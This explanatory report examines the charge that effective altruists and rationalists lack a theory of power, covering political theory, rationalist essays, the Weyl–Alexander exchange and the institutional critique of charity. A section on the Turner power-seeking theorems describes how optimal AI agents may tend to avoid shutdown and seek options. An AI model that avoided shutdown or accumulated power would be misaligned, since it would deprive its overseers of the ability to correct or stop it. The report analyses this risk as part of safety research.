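# Effective altruists, rationalists and power: the charge that they neglect politics and institutions

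## What is meant by power, and what is the complaint?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The rationalists are a neighbouring community concerned mainly with clear reasoning and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. People from the two communities now direct billions of dollars in donations, and some of them hold posts in AI companies and in government. Critics, including some members, say that both communities think carefully about how to do good but poorly about who holds power, how people win it, and how it affects them afterwards.

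Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s. Democracy's *The Long Long Long Run* traces the movement's ideas to two philosophers, Peter Singer and William MacAskill. Singer had argued since the 1970s that well-off people owe help to distant strangers. In 2009 MacAskill and Toby Ord, both then at Oxford, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. MacAskill went on to co-found the careers service 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In New York, two former hedge-fund analysts had started GiveWell, which looks for the charities that achieve the most per dollar. Some effective altruists later turned to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They drew on the work of Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher. According to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, Bostrom drew attention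 in the early 2000s with the concept of existential risk.

The rationalists began as the readers of two blogs. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias from 2006, and Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009. He had already co-founded the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The danger of machines more capable than people was a theme of the blogs from the start.

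Both movements supplied members to what this report calls the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, advocates, funders and officials who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many people in that community belong to neither movement. Outsiders often treat all three groups as one. The New Atlantis, for example, calls Yudkowsky one of effective altruism's leaders, which is imprecise because the community he built was the rationalist one.

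The groups also share a funder. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The organisation began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give over $4 billion and that it first supported AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The money has gone to causes including global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community itself, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

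### Power to and power over

"Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes one wants, such as a charity's ability to prevent malaria by delivering bed nets to a million households. "Power over" is the ability to make other people act, or refrain from acting, as one wants. A donor who could close that charity by withdrawing a grant has power over its staff. The two kinds of power often occur together, and neither is bad in itself. The political theorist Steven Lukes (2012) notes that parents and teachers ideally use their power over others in those people's interests. The complaint against effective altruists and rationalists mostly concerns "power over", and political scientists have argued since the 1950s about what that consists of.

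Suppose a company wants to build a factory in a small town, and the town council must decide whether to allow it. Some residents want the jobs and others fear the fumes.

The simplest account looks at who gets their way. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl gave the idea a measure. Take the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and subtract the probability that B does it if A does not:

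M = P(B does x | A acts) − P(B does x | A does not act)

If the council would approve the factory with probability 0.3 when left alone, and with probability 0.8 once the company promises to hire locally, the company's power over that vote, M, is the difference, 0.5. If the council would have approved the factory anyway, M is zero. Dahl's example was a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. He has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right without his command.

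Dahl also insisted that a statement about power is nearly empty until it specifies the resources behind that power, the means of using them and the range of behaviour affected. He saw no valid way to combine power over different people in different matters into one score. So "how powerful are effective altruists?" has no single answer. A funder might have great power over which AI safety projects go ahead and almost none over a parliament.

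In a later study of New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl and his colleagues looked at which groups prevailed on key issues, found that different groups won on different ones, and concluded that the city had no ruling elite. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought this method missed half the subject. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) described "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. In the factory town, the council might hold a public debate about which of two sites to use, while the chair keeps fumes off the agenda. The worried residents never lose a vote on fumes because none is held, so a researcher who counted votes would find nothing wrong.

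Textbooks often present this as a refutation of Dahl's definition. The political scientist David Baldwin disagrees, and points out that Bachrach and Baratz never cite the 1957 article. Baldwin seems to be right, because a company that gets a chair to drop an item the chair would otherwise have put on the agenda has power in exactly Dahl's sense. If there was a flaw, it was in what the New Haven researchers chose to observe.

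Lukes went further, arguing that the powerful may avert conflict altogether by shaping what other people want, with or without meaning to. Imagine that the company has been in town for sixty years, pays for the school and the newspaper, and has taught three generations to associate the factory's smell with wages. No one objects to a second factory. But a town that had weighed the fumes and genuinely preferred the jobs would look the same from outside, and Lukes concedes that the most contested part of the theory is its claim that power can mislead people about their own interests. The anthropologist James Scott studied slaves, serfs and prisoners and concluded that apparent consent is often feigned, with people deferring in public and dissenting in private. An investigator would need some comparison to tell these cases apart, such as what residents say anonymously or after an independent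 health survey.

### Legitimacy and domination

Legitimacy is the accepted right of a person or body to decide for others. Residents who lose a fair council vote on a factory may hate the factory but still think the council was entitled to approve it. If the mayor and the company had agreed on the factory privately, the residents would also resent how the decision was made, probably for longer. Bachrach and Baratz distinguish authority from power using the example of a sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot. If the man halts because he believes soldiers should obey sentries, and not because of the gun, they call the relation authority. Bodies with legitimacy can therefore govern with few threats. A research group may have excellent arguments and a large budget but no legitimacy. If Lukes is right that power can produce acceptance, then people's acceptance of an arrangement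 is weaker evidence that it is just than it seems.

Domination concerns power that its holder may never use. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived a strand of republican thought, holds that a person is unfree when subject to someone else's unchecked will, even if that someone is kind. In a preface to *Power: A Radical View* that Circus Bazaar published in 2025, Lukes describes the test as whether people can "look each other in the eye" without fear or deference. Suppose the factory's owner also owns every house in town but has never raised a rent or evicted anyone. Dahl's measure might register nothing for decades, even though the tenants watch what they say when the owner walks in.

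Gwilym David Blunt's *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power* applies this idea to large-scale giving. Blunt imagines a billionaire who offers you a far better life if you become his slave, and who promises never to use his power against your interests. Blunt would refuse, arguing that a right that depends on someone's whim is only a privilege. He grants that the Gates Foundation, which spends roughly $5 billion a year, has been more farsighted about pandemics than most states, but he still wants such power constrained, even if that makes it somewhat less effective.

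It is doubtful how far the analogy holds, because a charity, unlike a slave, can refuse what it is offered. The analogy fits better where the recipient has no other source of money, as when one foundation pays for most of a country's clinics or most of a research field. Someone who judges actions by their results will also ask how many deaths the constraint is worth, and Blunt does not try to give a number.

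### Wolfendale's complaint

*The Weight of Forever* (2022), by the philosopher Peter Wolfendale, is the best-known short statement of the criticism. It reviews MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which makes the popular case for longtermism. MacAskill compares present-day society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set for a very long time, and he urges readers towards political activism, spreading good ideas, having children and building a movement. Wolfendale finds the book's politics naive. MacAskill tells readers to be as ambitious as possible, to the point of shaping all later history, but to seek only gradual change within existing arrangements. His programme combines market solutions, lobbying and philanthropy, and in Wolfendale's view it leaves the dominant institutions uncriticised. Wolfendale concludes that the book approaches politics "without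 a working theory of power", meaning an account of how to fight power, win it and resist its corrupting influences.

Wolfendale gives these requirements in half a sentence and does not develop them, but the factory town supplies some content.

Fighting power means opposing people who gain from what one wants to stop. The residents need to know what is stopping them. If it is a council vote, they need to win over councillors. If the chair is keeping fumes off the agenda, winning over councillors one at a time may not help, and they need a way to force a hearing. If their neighbours see no problem, they need evidence and time to persuade them.

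Winning power means getting into a position to decide, and staying there. MacAskill partly explains how people do this. According to Democracy's reviewer, he holds that some turns in history depended on a small number of specific actions, and credits the moral claims of abolitionists with ending slavery in the British Empire. His account explains how a few committed people can change minds, but it is less help to residents who have the better argument and face a company with four hundred jobs to offer.

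Wolfendale calls the requirement to resist corruption perhaps the most important. Someone who takes office to clean up the river acquires a salary, flatterers and a reason to seek re-election, and may come to believe that whatever keeps them in office is good for the river. Good intentions at the outset offer little protection, because holding office can change them. Audits, fixed terms and colleagues with the power to say no are safeguards that do not depend on the official's intentions.

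In a footnote, Wolfendale writes that MacAskill already has more influence and resources than nearly any academic philosopher has ever had, through the organisations he founded and the partnerships he arranged. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* describes MacAskill's Effective Ventures as a federation of ten research centres, charities and philanthropic enterprises. Wolfendale calls MacAskill's influence a sobering truth for his critics, and thinks it obliges them to be more serious than academics usually are. He adds that the revelations about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes, emerged while he was writing and reinforced his point. MacAskill knew how to acquire influence, so the complaint is that his book offered no matching account of how to hold it safely.

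Wolfendale's essay reviews one popular book, which is a narrow basis for a verdict on two communities. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), which recommends the essay, points out that MacAskill meant the book to help build a movement, so the standards of a journal article do not apply. Wolfendale anticipates that defence and replies that a call to action needs an account of action. Blunt extended the phrase to the whole of effective altruism. Neither Wolfendale's essay nor Blunt's examines rationalists' own explanations of politics, such as "mistake theory", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for treating political disagreement as error to be corrected.

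### Four charges

People who repeat the complaint tend to run together four accusations, which need different evidence and could easily have different answers.

One complaint is that the communities ignore institutions, the lasting sets of rules and roles, such as courts, ministries, markets and company boards, that cause much of the harm donors try to relieve. As a blanket claim, this is false of their largest funder, Coefficient Giving. It describes itself as the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns to loosen planning rules, and says its grantees led the way to new housing laws in New York and California. A more careful critic would say that effective altruists reform institutions when they can estimate the benefit, but don't try to change the arrangements that let donors make such decisions.

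Another complaint is that effective altruists do not see their own power. Blunt says that they failed to appreciate the power they were gaining, and that they regard power as a mostly benign tool, the same in kind whether one person pulls a child from a pond or a foundation sets a health agenda. Testing this complaint would mean looking at how they govern their own organisations and whether anyone outside can overrule a major donor.

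Another accusation is that they lose political contests, which can be checked against the record on boards, bills and elections. This accusation and the charge that they hold unnoticed power can both be true, because a movement can have money, clever staff and access to ministers and still fail to change a single vote. Bachrach and Baratz warn against mistaking the instruments of power for power itself, and suggest that the United States made this mistake when it armed Chiang Kai-shek's side in the Chinese civil war.

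The last accusation is that power corrupts them. This is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing the same people before and after they gained power. A safety researcher who defends an AI company after working there for five years may have changed, or may have joined because they already agreed with it. Blunt's evidence is that the movement's early norms of frugality gave way, argument by argument, to claims about effectiveness, until one of its organisations owned a manor house outside Oxford. This shows that the norms changed, but not whether the people became worse or only richer.

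The remedies can also conflict. Advocates who keep losing in a legislature could hire lobbyists, cultivate donors and keep their plans private, but each step would give them more of the unchecked power that worries Blunt. He would accept constraints that made them less effective, but a critic who mainly objects that they lose would not.

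## How do rationalists and effective altruists explain power themselves?

Rationalists have been writing about politics since the first months of Overcoming Bias, and effective altruists have borrowed much of that writing. Their explanations account better for why decent people get stuck in bad arrangements than for how some people come to command others.

### Avoiding partisan argument

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), Yudkowsky gave the rationalists their best-known rule about politics. He argued that humans evolved in groups where taking the wrong side in an argument could get a person killed, so people still react to political questions with loyalty before they think. Once they have picked a side, they support every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because anything else feels like treachery. Even a scientist who weighs evidence calmly at work may start repeating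 slogans about a political issue such as the minimum wage.

Yudkowsky's example is a puzzle from AI research. All Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky complained that using Nixon distracts readers from the logic and makes Republicans feel unwelcome, for no gain. He advised writers to pick another example or, if they needed a political one, to use Louis XVI.

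In the post, Yudkowsky calls politics an important domain for individuals to reason about, but a terrible one to learn on. Members of the community have worried that people came to avoid politics more than he advised. A 2012 LessWrong post was titled "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer". In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described power dynamics as a "blind spot or blurry spot" in the community's picture of the world, especially around AI. None of this proves that the advice caused the gap, since people who enjoy logic puzzles may have disliked politics anyway.

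Yudkowsky's post explains why partisans reason badly, but not who gains when a question becomes partisan or why one side wins. Some of the rationalists' own questions are political whatever examples they use to discuss them. Anyone who plans to give a very powerful machine values has to decide whose values count and by how much, which is close to writing a constitution.

### Coordination failure

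Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, explained bad outcomes without a villain, through the "multipolar trap", a competition in which anyone can get ahead by giving up something else they value. Those who give it up win, and the rest copy them or drop out. Soon everyone has the same rank as before but has lost what they gave up. In one of his examples, many fish farms share a lake, and each owner saves money by switching off a filter that keeps the water clean for all.

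In a coordination failure like this, nearly everyone dislikes the outcome, but nobody can escape it by acting alone. For example, two AI companies might each have to decide whether to test a new model for a year or release it now. The table gives the value of each result, first to company A and then to company B.

| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A releases now** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

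If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 2 by testing and 4 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both release and get 4, although each would get 6 if both tested. Neither chief executive needs to be reckless for this to happen. If a more ethical chief executive took over A and insisted on testing, A would fall from 4 to 2 and B would rise to 8.

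Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) adds two reasons why a society may fail to fix a known problem. Decision-makers may gain nothing personally by deciding well, or they may have no reliable way to learn what others already know. Yudkowsky used the first reason to explain why the Bank of Japan kept its policy, in his view, ruinously tight for years. He mainly wanted to work out when an outsider can reasonably expect to know better than the experts, and the book offers less on how to get the experts to change course.

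The usual remedy for a coordination failure is to change the payoffs. Suppose a regulator fines any company that releases early, and the fine is 3. Releasing early then brings 5 if the rival tests and 1 if the rival also releases early, so both companies do better to test. But the regulator must be able to make both companies pay, which is power over them in Dahl's sense. The table doesn't show where the regulator gets that power, or how it keeps it once the companies start lobbying. It also leaves out the public, which bears much of the risk from an untested model.

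Suppose instead that A's lead is large enough for it to benefit from a race, so that when both companies release, A gets 7 and B gets 3. Both still release, but A now prefers the race to a joint delay, which would bring it only 6, so it has a reason to fight the regulator. In either case, A's executives can say that competition leaves them no choice. An analyst who expects coordination failures will be inclined to believe them, even when the real obstacle is that A prefers things as they are.

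Alexander's own remedy goes much further than a fine. He considers authoritarian rule, but doubts that such a society could compete with less restricted ones. He concludes that humanity's best hope is a "Gardener", a superintelligent machine that would pursue human values and be strong enough to end the competition. By Pettit's standard of freedom, the Gardener would dominate everyone living under it, however kind it was.

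### Mistake and conflict

Four years later, in *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), Alexander described two ways people explain political disagreement, and admitted to simplifying both. Mistake theorists treat politics as medicine. The state is ill, everyone is a doctor, and the doctors argue because the diagnosis is difficult or because some of them are bad at their jobs. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between groups with different interests, above all between a rich few and everyone else.

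In a debate over the minimum wage, a mistake theorist wants to know what the studies show about jobs, while a conflict theorist wants to know who paid for them. Alexander's conflict theorist compares political debate to asking the boss for a raise, where both sides can make arguments but the result depends mostly on how much power each has. Mistake theorists also fear that democracy gives too much say to voters who know little, while conflict theorists fear that it gives ordinary voters too little because money can buy elections.

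Alexander then divided each camp into "easy" and "hard" versions. Easy mistake theorists blame stupidity, while hard ones blame the difficulty of the questions. Easy conflict theorists see villains, while hard ones see a clash between worldviews that each make sense from within. He placed his own blog among the hard mistake theorists, but admitted that he had wrongly treated conflict theorists as people who had made an easy mistake. He still thought conflict theory was probably less helpful, though he was less confident than before. Richard Ngo, who went on to work at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, disputed that judgement three weeks later in *In defence of conflict theory* (2018).

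Readers quickly found a flaw in Alexander's scheme. He had started from a magazine article which claimed that socialists ignore rent-seeking (using political influence to collect wealth without creating any) and principal-agent problems (which arise when someone acting for others has different aims from theirs). He treated both ideas as tools of mistake theory, but readers replied that both are about people whose interests clash. To show why mistake theorists value open debate, Alexander had also imagined a hospital owned by a drug company that fires doctors for prescribing rival products and suppresses unwelcome studies. One reader pointed out that a patient in that hospital had better be a conflict theorist.

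In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), Alexander accepted these points and revised his account. Everyone knows that special interests exist, he wrote, so the difference must lie in what people treat as normal. Some see a government that serves the public with a bit of corruption, while others see a machine for handing out favours that happens to feed some hungry people. He added that mistake theorists hope to be referees, who design rules such as religious freedom or federalism to avoid the fight, while conflict theorists want to win it.

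The conflict theorist in the original essay also objects that neutrality between the powerful and the powerless always favours the powerful, and Alexander does not answer this there. If the council in the factory town agrees to judge a second factory on the evidence alone, the company can pay for three studies of jobs, while the residents cannot afford one study of fumes. If the chair also asks everyone to assume good faith, a resident who asks who paid for the studies is breaking the rules of the debate. Ngo later claimed that such charitable norms had protected powerful people. But neutrality does not always favour the powerful. People without power fought for the secret ballot, which is also a neutral rule, because open voting let landlords and employers punish them. Neutral rules do tend to favour whoever can spend more, which may be a reason to limit the spending but is hardly a reason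 to give up the rules.

Effective altruists have used the distinction to understand their own critics. *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, applies it to criticism of billionaire philanthropy. Blunt's objection to donors' unchecked power doesn't fit either category well, because he isn't accusing large foundations of a mistake or fighting for a share of their money. Neither theory, as Alexander describes them, has a real place for legitimacy, since mistake theory treats politics as a matter of finding the right answer and conflict theory treats it as a matter of winning.

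By 2025 Alexander had become more opposed to conflict theory, which he now defined as the belief that political disagreements come from material interests. *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* (2025) begins with the free-rider problem. A person who earns $1 million a year would save $50,000 from a tax cut worth 5% of income. But if a million rich people are already campaigning for the cut, one more makes almost no difference, so a selfish person would leave the campaigning to them.

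Alexander also argues that people's interests are a poor predictor of their opinions. In 2017 the US government capped a tax deduction that mattered mostly to well-paid people in states with high taxes. He estimates that the cap cost them about 5% of their salaries, but they hardly protested. Covid vaccines caused an uproar, although hardly anyone outside the drug companies stood to make money from them. He thinks people support whatever lets them feel good about themselves and humiliate those who have humiliated them.

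This is good evidence about what angers ordinary voters, but weaker evidence about who gets their way. Free riding matters much less when a few actors each have a great deal at stake, and Alexander exempts people as powerful as Elon Musk, who could tip a coalition alone. Those are the people critics worry about. Public anger is also a poor guide to what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecisions, because an issue that never reaches the agenda may never make anyone angry. Alexander also confined conflict theory to material interests, which left out the clash of worldviews he had included in the "hard" version seven years earlier.

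### Weyl and Alexander on technocracy

E. Glen Weyl, an economist who designs auctions and other economic mechanisms, thinks rationalists trust people like him too much. In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, Weyl (2019) defines technocracy as the view that experts with formal training should settle most policy, while the public judges only the final results. He names effective altruism and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue good or intended goals, as extreme cases of this view.

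Weyl starts from the fact that every formal model leaves things out, because a model as detailed as the world would be useless. Designers tend to leave out what their own social class does not notice. People outside that class may know what is missing, but they cannot express it in the model's language, and if they may judge only results, they cannot object until after a disaster. In radio spectrum auctions, one of Weyl's examples, the designs were so complicated that few outsiders could criticise them, and he says that specialists friendly with the designers profited by gaming them. He wants experts to accept somewhat less efficient designs that ordinary people can understand, criticise and alter.

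Weyl compares AI alignment to asking how to ensure that a brilliant dictator serves the public, a comparison that closely fits Alexander's Gardener. He says most democrats would refuse to have such a dictator, and would judge a friendly one mainly by how much power she gave away. He would put the effort into institutions that stop any small group or machine from holding so much power.

Alexander replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021) that critics of expert rule always bring up Soviet collective farms, the planned city of Brasília and Robert Moses's rebuilding of New York. They leave out compulsory vaccination and court-ordered school desegregation, where he thinks experts or judges were right to override furious local opposition. He also argued that the usual examples don't fit Weyl's definition of technocracy, since Moses had no training in planning and nobody tested Brasília against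 a control city before building it. Alexander thinks the word "technocracy" mixes up several questions, such as whether a plan comes from above, whether experts or the public decide, whether anyone consults the people affected, and whether decisions follow a fixed rule or someone's judgement.

His defence of fixed rules is in effect a theory of how to check power. Politicians who draw electoral districts line by line can favour their own party as much as they like. A short algorithm that divides the state into compact districts may be clumsy, but it can favour a party only slightly, and anyone can inspect it, unlike an admissions officer's hunch about an applicant.

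Alexander also defended the effective altruists' record. A few months before Covid-19, Weyl had dismissed their interest in extremely unlikely catastrophes, including biological ones. Coefficient Giving had by then spent almost $50 million on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Alexander conceded that effective altruists had mostly not worked on preventing totalitarianism. They had always thought it important, he wrote, but it seemed less tractable and less neglected than other problems.

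In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl conceded that he knew the rationalists less well than he should, and said that he designs mechanisms for a living and is not against them. But he held to his main point, that a group calls its method a "mechanism" to claim that its own reasoning is uniquely unbiased and that it owes no answer to anyone who reasons differently. He also objected that experts did not invent desegregation, which followed decades of community activism. *On Scott contra Weyl*, a commentary on the exchange, found Weyl's view mostly sensible apart from his misunderstandings of the rationalists. It reserved the label "bad technocracy" for experts who do as they please, such as the surgeons who once refused to wash their hands.

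Weyl seems to be right about desegregation. Nine judges gave the order, but campaigners brought the cases and kept up the pressure on officials who would have preferred to ignore the ruling. Alexander makes the better case about fixed rules, up to a point. A rule restrains the person who applies it but not the person who chooses it, and people who can inspect a rule may still be unable to change it. Alexander did not answer the dictator comparison. He said it would be kinder to pass over Weyl's entire section on AI, which is the part of the essay most directly about power.

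### Power as a range of options

The AI safety community's most exact definition of power is mathematical. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether an AI system would tend to seek power whatever its goal. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which makes it a kind of "power to".

Their agent moves between states of the world. A reward function R gives each state a number for how good it is. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards: if γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value. V\*(s) is the largest total of discounted rewards that the agent can collect if it starts in state s. The power of that state is then

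POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent can reach only one end state from s, and it will stay there forever. If that state has reward r, the agent collects γr + γ²r + γ³r + …, which equals γr/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r. The average value of r is 1/2, so the POWER of s is 1/2.

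With three end states to choose from, the agent picks whichever is best under the reward function it has. The chance that all three rewards are below some number x is x³, so the average of the largest is

∫₀¹ (1 − x³) dx = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

Two end states give 2/3, and n of them give n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

Turner and colleagues proved that if the options open from one state include a copy of those open from another, then most reward functions make the first state at least as powerful. Because an agent that has shut down has only one option left, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown in many environments. But the move that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be the best one. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4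 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second move is twice as likely to be the best one.

The formula does better than Dahl's measure on the landlord who owns every house in town and never evicts anyone, because it counts options he never uses. But it leaves out obedience, consent and legitimacy. If one person can reach three futures because she has three packets of seed, and another can reach three because three villages obey him, both score 3/4. The model treats other people only as part of the surroundings, and whoever builds it must decide beforehand whether the villagers will obey. So the formula cannot explain why they obey or predict when they will stop.

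David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that such theorems establish much about the danger from AI either. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he notes that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. At most, they show what might happen if designers used no judgement at all.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than either, that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent might also seek POWER for a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

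He also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting its options. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, among which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either designers have an easy fix, or a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

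Moreover, "most reward functions" means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. If someone swapped the values a man places on helping an old woman across the street and on robbing her, he would rob her. That does not mean he could easily have become a robber, and the training of an AI system, however imperfect, is not a random shuffle.

These are sound objections to reading the theorems as a prediction. Turner and colleagues said they took no view on when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible, and Turner later came to think that the focus on perfectly optimal agents was misleading. His 2022 sequel with Prasad Tadepalli covers many agents that are not optimal, but it does not remove the problem with shuffling. Thorstad is less persuasive when he argues that real systems understand morality well enough to be safe. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI,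 whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused, but a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task.

Turner's concerns have since shifted towards power over people. One of his worries in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) was that power and wealth could become centralised in opaque decision-making systems and in the hands of their owners. Others in the community have recently begun to study this danger in detail.

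### Organisations and hidden motives

Some rationalists have studied how power works inside organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz began his series *Immoral Mazes* (2019–2020) by arguing, against Alexander, that competition is seldom fierce enough to destroy everything people value. He thinks the middle management of large organisations is an exception. His main source is *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall's study of managers in American corporations.

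In a company with many layers of management, nobody can easily measure what a middle manager contributes, so superiors promote people they feel they can rely on. Candidates compete to show that they will put the boss's interests ahead of the product, the truth and their own families. Those who hold something back fall behind, and those who rise promote people like themselves. After enough rounds of promotion, honestly reporting bad news can look like disloyalty. This begins to answer Wolfendale's question about how power corrupts, because it shows how it can corrupt people who arrived with good intentions. Much of Mowshowitz's advice is to stay out of such places or leave them. That protects the person who leaves, but the organisation keeps its power and loses someone who might have objected.

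*The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), by Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, argues that people hide their selfish motives even from themselves, because a person who sincerely believes in his own generosity is more convincing. Donors give more when others are watching and rarely check what their gifts achieve. Voters often act as though they care more about proving their loyalty to a side than about improving policy. If Simler and Hanson are right, someone who believes he is taking a powerful job for the good of humanity may be after status and unable to discover this by introspection. The theory is hard to test, since a sceptic can find a hidden motive behind any act of kindness. But it suggests that people who design institutions should plan for motives that members will never admit to.

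Samo Burja, an essayist with many rationalist readers, comes closest to explaining how people win power and keep it. He distinguishes borrowed power, which somebody else can take back, from owned power, which nobody can easily remove. A minister whom the prime minister can dismiss has borrowed most of her authority, while a founder with a loyal staff and a controlling share of the votes owns his. By the same test, a safety researcher whose influence depends on an employer's goodwill has only borrowed it. Burja also argues that a few exceptional founders create the institutions that work, and that these decay when a successor inherits the position without the skill. He supports this with historical cases he chose himself, so it is hard to know how many founders don't fit the pattern. He also writes mostly from the founder's point of view, and gives much less attention to the people who must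 live with the founder's decisions and might want to refuse them.

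## Does comparing the effects of donations leave institutions out?

Effective altruists usually choose between charities by asking what one more donation to each would achieve. Critics charge that this makes them neglect institutions, an objection philosophers call the institutional critique. It became prominent in 2015, when Singer and MacAskill both published books for a general audience. Critics have used the name for several arguments, and answering one often doesn't answer the others.

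### The donor's point of view

*Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, reviews MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, which explains the method. MacAskill tells readers to count only the difference they make themselves. A doctor who moves to a very poor country might save 300 lives over a career, but if she stayed at home, someone else would probably take the post and save most of them. A financier could give $50,000 a year for forty years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. MacAskill estimates that the charity saves a life for every $3,400, so these donations would save about 580 people who would otherwise have died.

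Srinivasan objects that such calculations "presuppose that everyone else will continue to conduct business as usual". Each donor takes laws, trade rules and other people's behaviour as given and looks for the unmet need where their money would do the most good. If every donor reasons this way, nobody asks what they could change together. She also complains that MacAskill does not address the deep sources of misery, such as debt, war and the exploitation of labour, and that effective altruists try to understand power only to align themselves with it.

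Her main evidence is a single book, and she softens her own verdict. She sees no reason in principle why effective altruists should not back an anti-capitalist revolution if that would do the most good. Halfway through reading the book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda.

Her point about numbers is harder to answer. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He put the historical odds of a politically ambitious student on her course entering Parliament at one in thirty, estimated the resources an average member controls, and valued her attempt at £8 million. Nobody has such odds for a revolution, or for any change so large that past cases are no guide. The method therefore produces its clearest estimates for projects that leave existing arrangements in place.

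### Charities and public services

In the same year, *Boston Review* ran a forum on effective altruism in which several contributors worried about how charities affect governments. The economist Daron Acemoglu compared the danger to that of vigilantes. People may welcome a vigilante where the police are useless, but then start to wonder why they should pay for police. In a country where citizens already distrust the state, a charity that takes over the clinics may make it harder for the state to earn trust or learn to do other things well.

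The political scientist Emily Clough (2015) argued in *Effective altruism's political blind spot* that charities can weaken the public services they work alongside. When a charity opens a better clinic, some families leave the public one, and officials hear fewer complaints. The public clinic then gets worse for the people who still depend on it, often the poorest. Effective altruists may not notice, because they rely heavily on randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people at random to receive a programme or not and then compare the two groups.

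An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose 400 families use a public clinic, and their health averages 60 on some scale. A charity opens a clinic with 100 places, and the families who get them rise to 80. Those families used to complain often to the district health office, and without that pressure the public clinic gets worse and the other 300 families fall to 50. A researcher who compares the two groups in a trial will find a benefit of 30 points per family. But the charity's patients have gained only 20 points each, or 2,000 in all, while the others have lost 10 each, or 3,000 in all, so the charity has done more harm than good.

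If the public clinic falls only to 55, the others lose 1,500 points and the charity does good overall. The argument therefore depends on how far the public service declines, which can't be worked out from Clough's mechanism alone. Researchers could try to estimate the decline by comparing whole districts with and without the charity, but that comparison would miss a change in national policy.

Governments may also react directly to charity. Vox (2018) describes a hypothetical charity that opens hundreds of food banks in Kansas. The state then sees less need for food stamps and makes them harder to get. Residents could end up better or worse off, depending on how good the food banks are and what the state does with the money it saves.

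In *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, the political theorist Theodore Lechterman (2020) adds that free services from abroad draw capable people out of public agencies and give governments less reason to build a working tax system. *The charity trap*, a post on the EA Forum, counts more than 11,000 non-governmental organisations in Kenya with over 70,000 employees. These figures cover organisations of every kind, so they suggest how many staff public agencies could be losing, but they are weak evidence of how much of that loss effective altruists cause.

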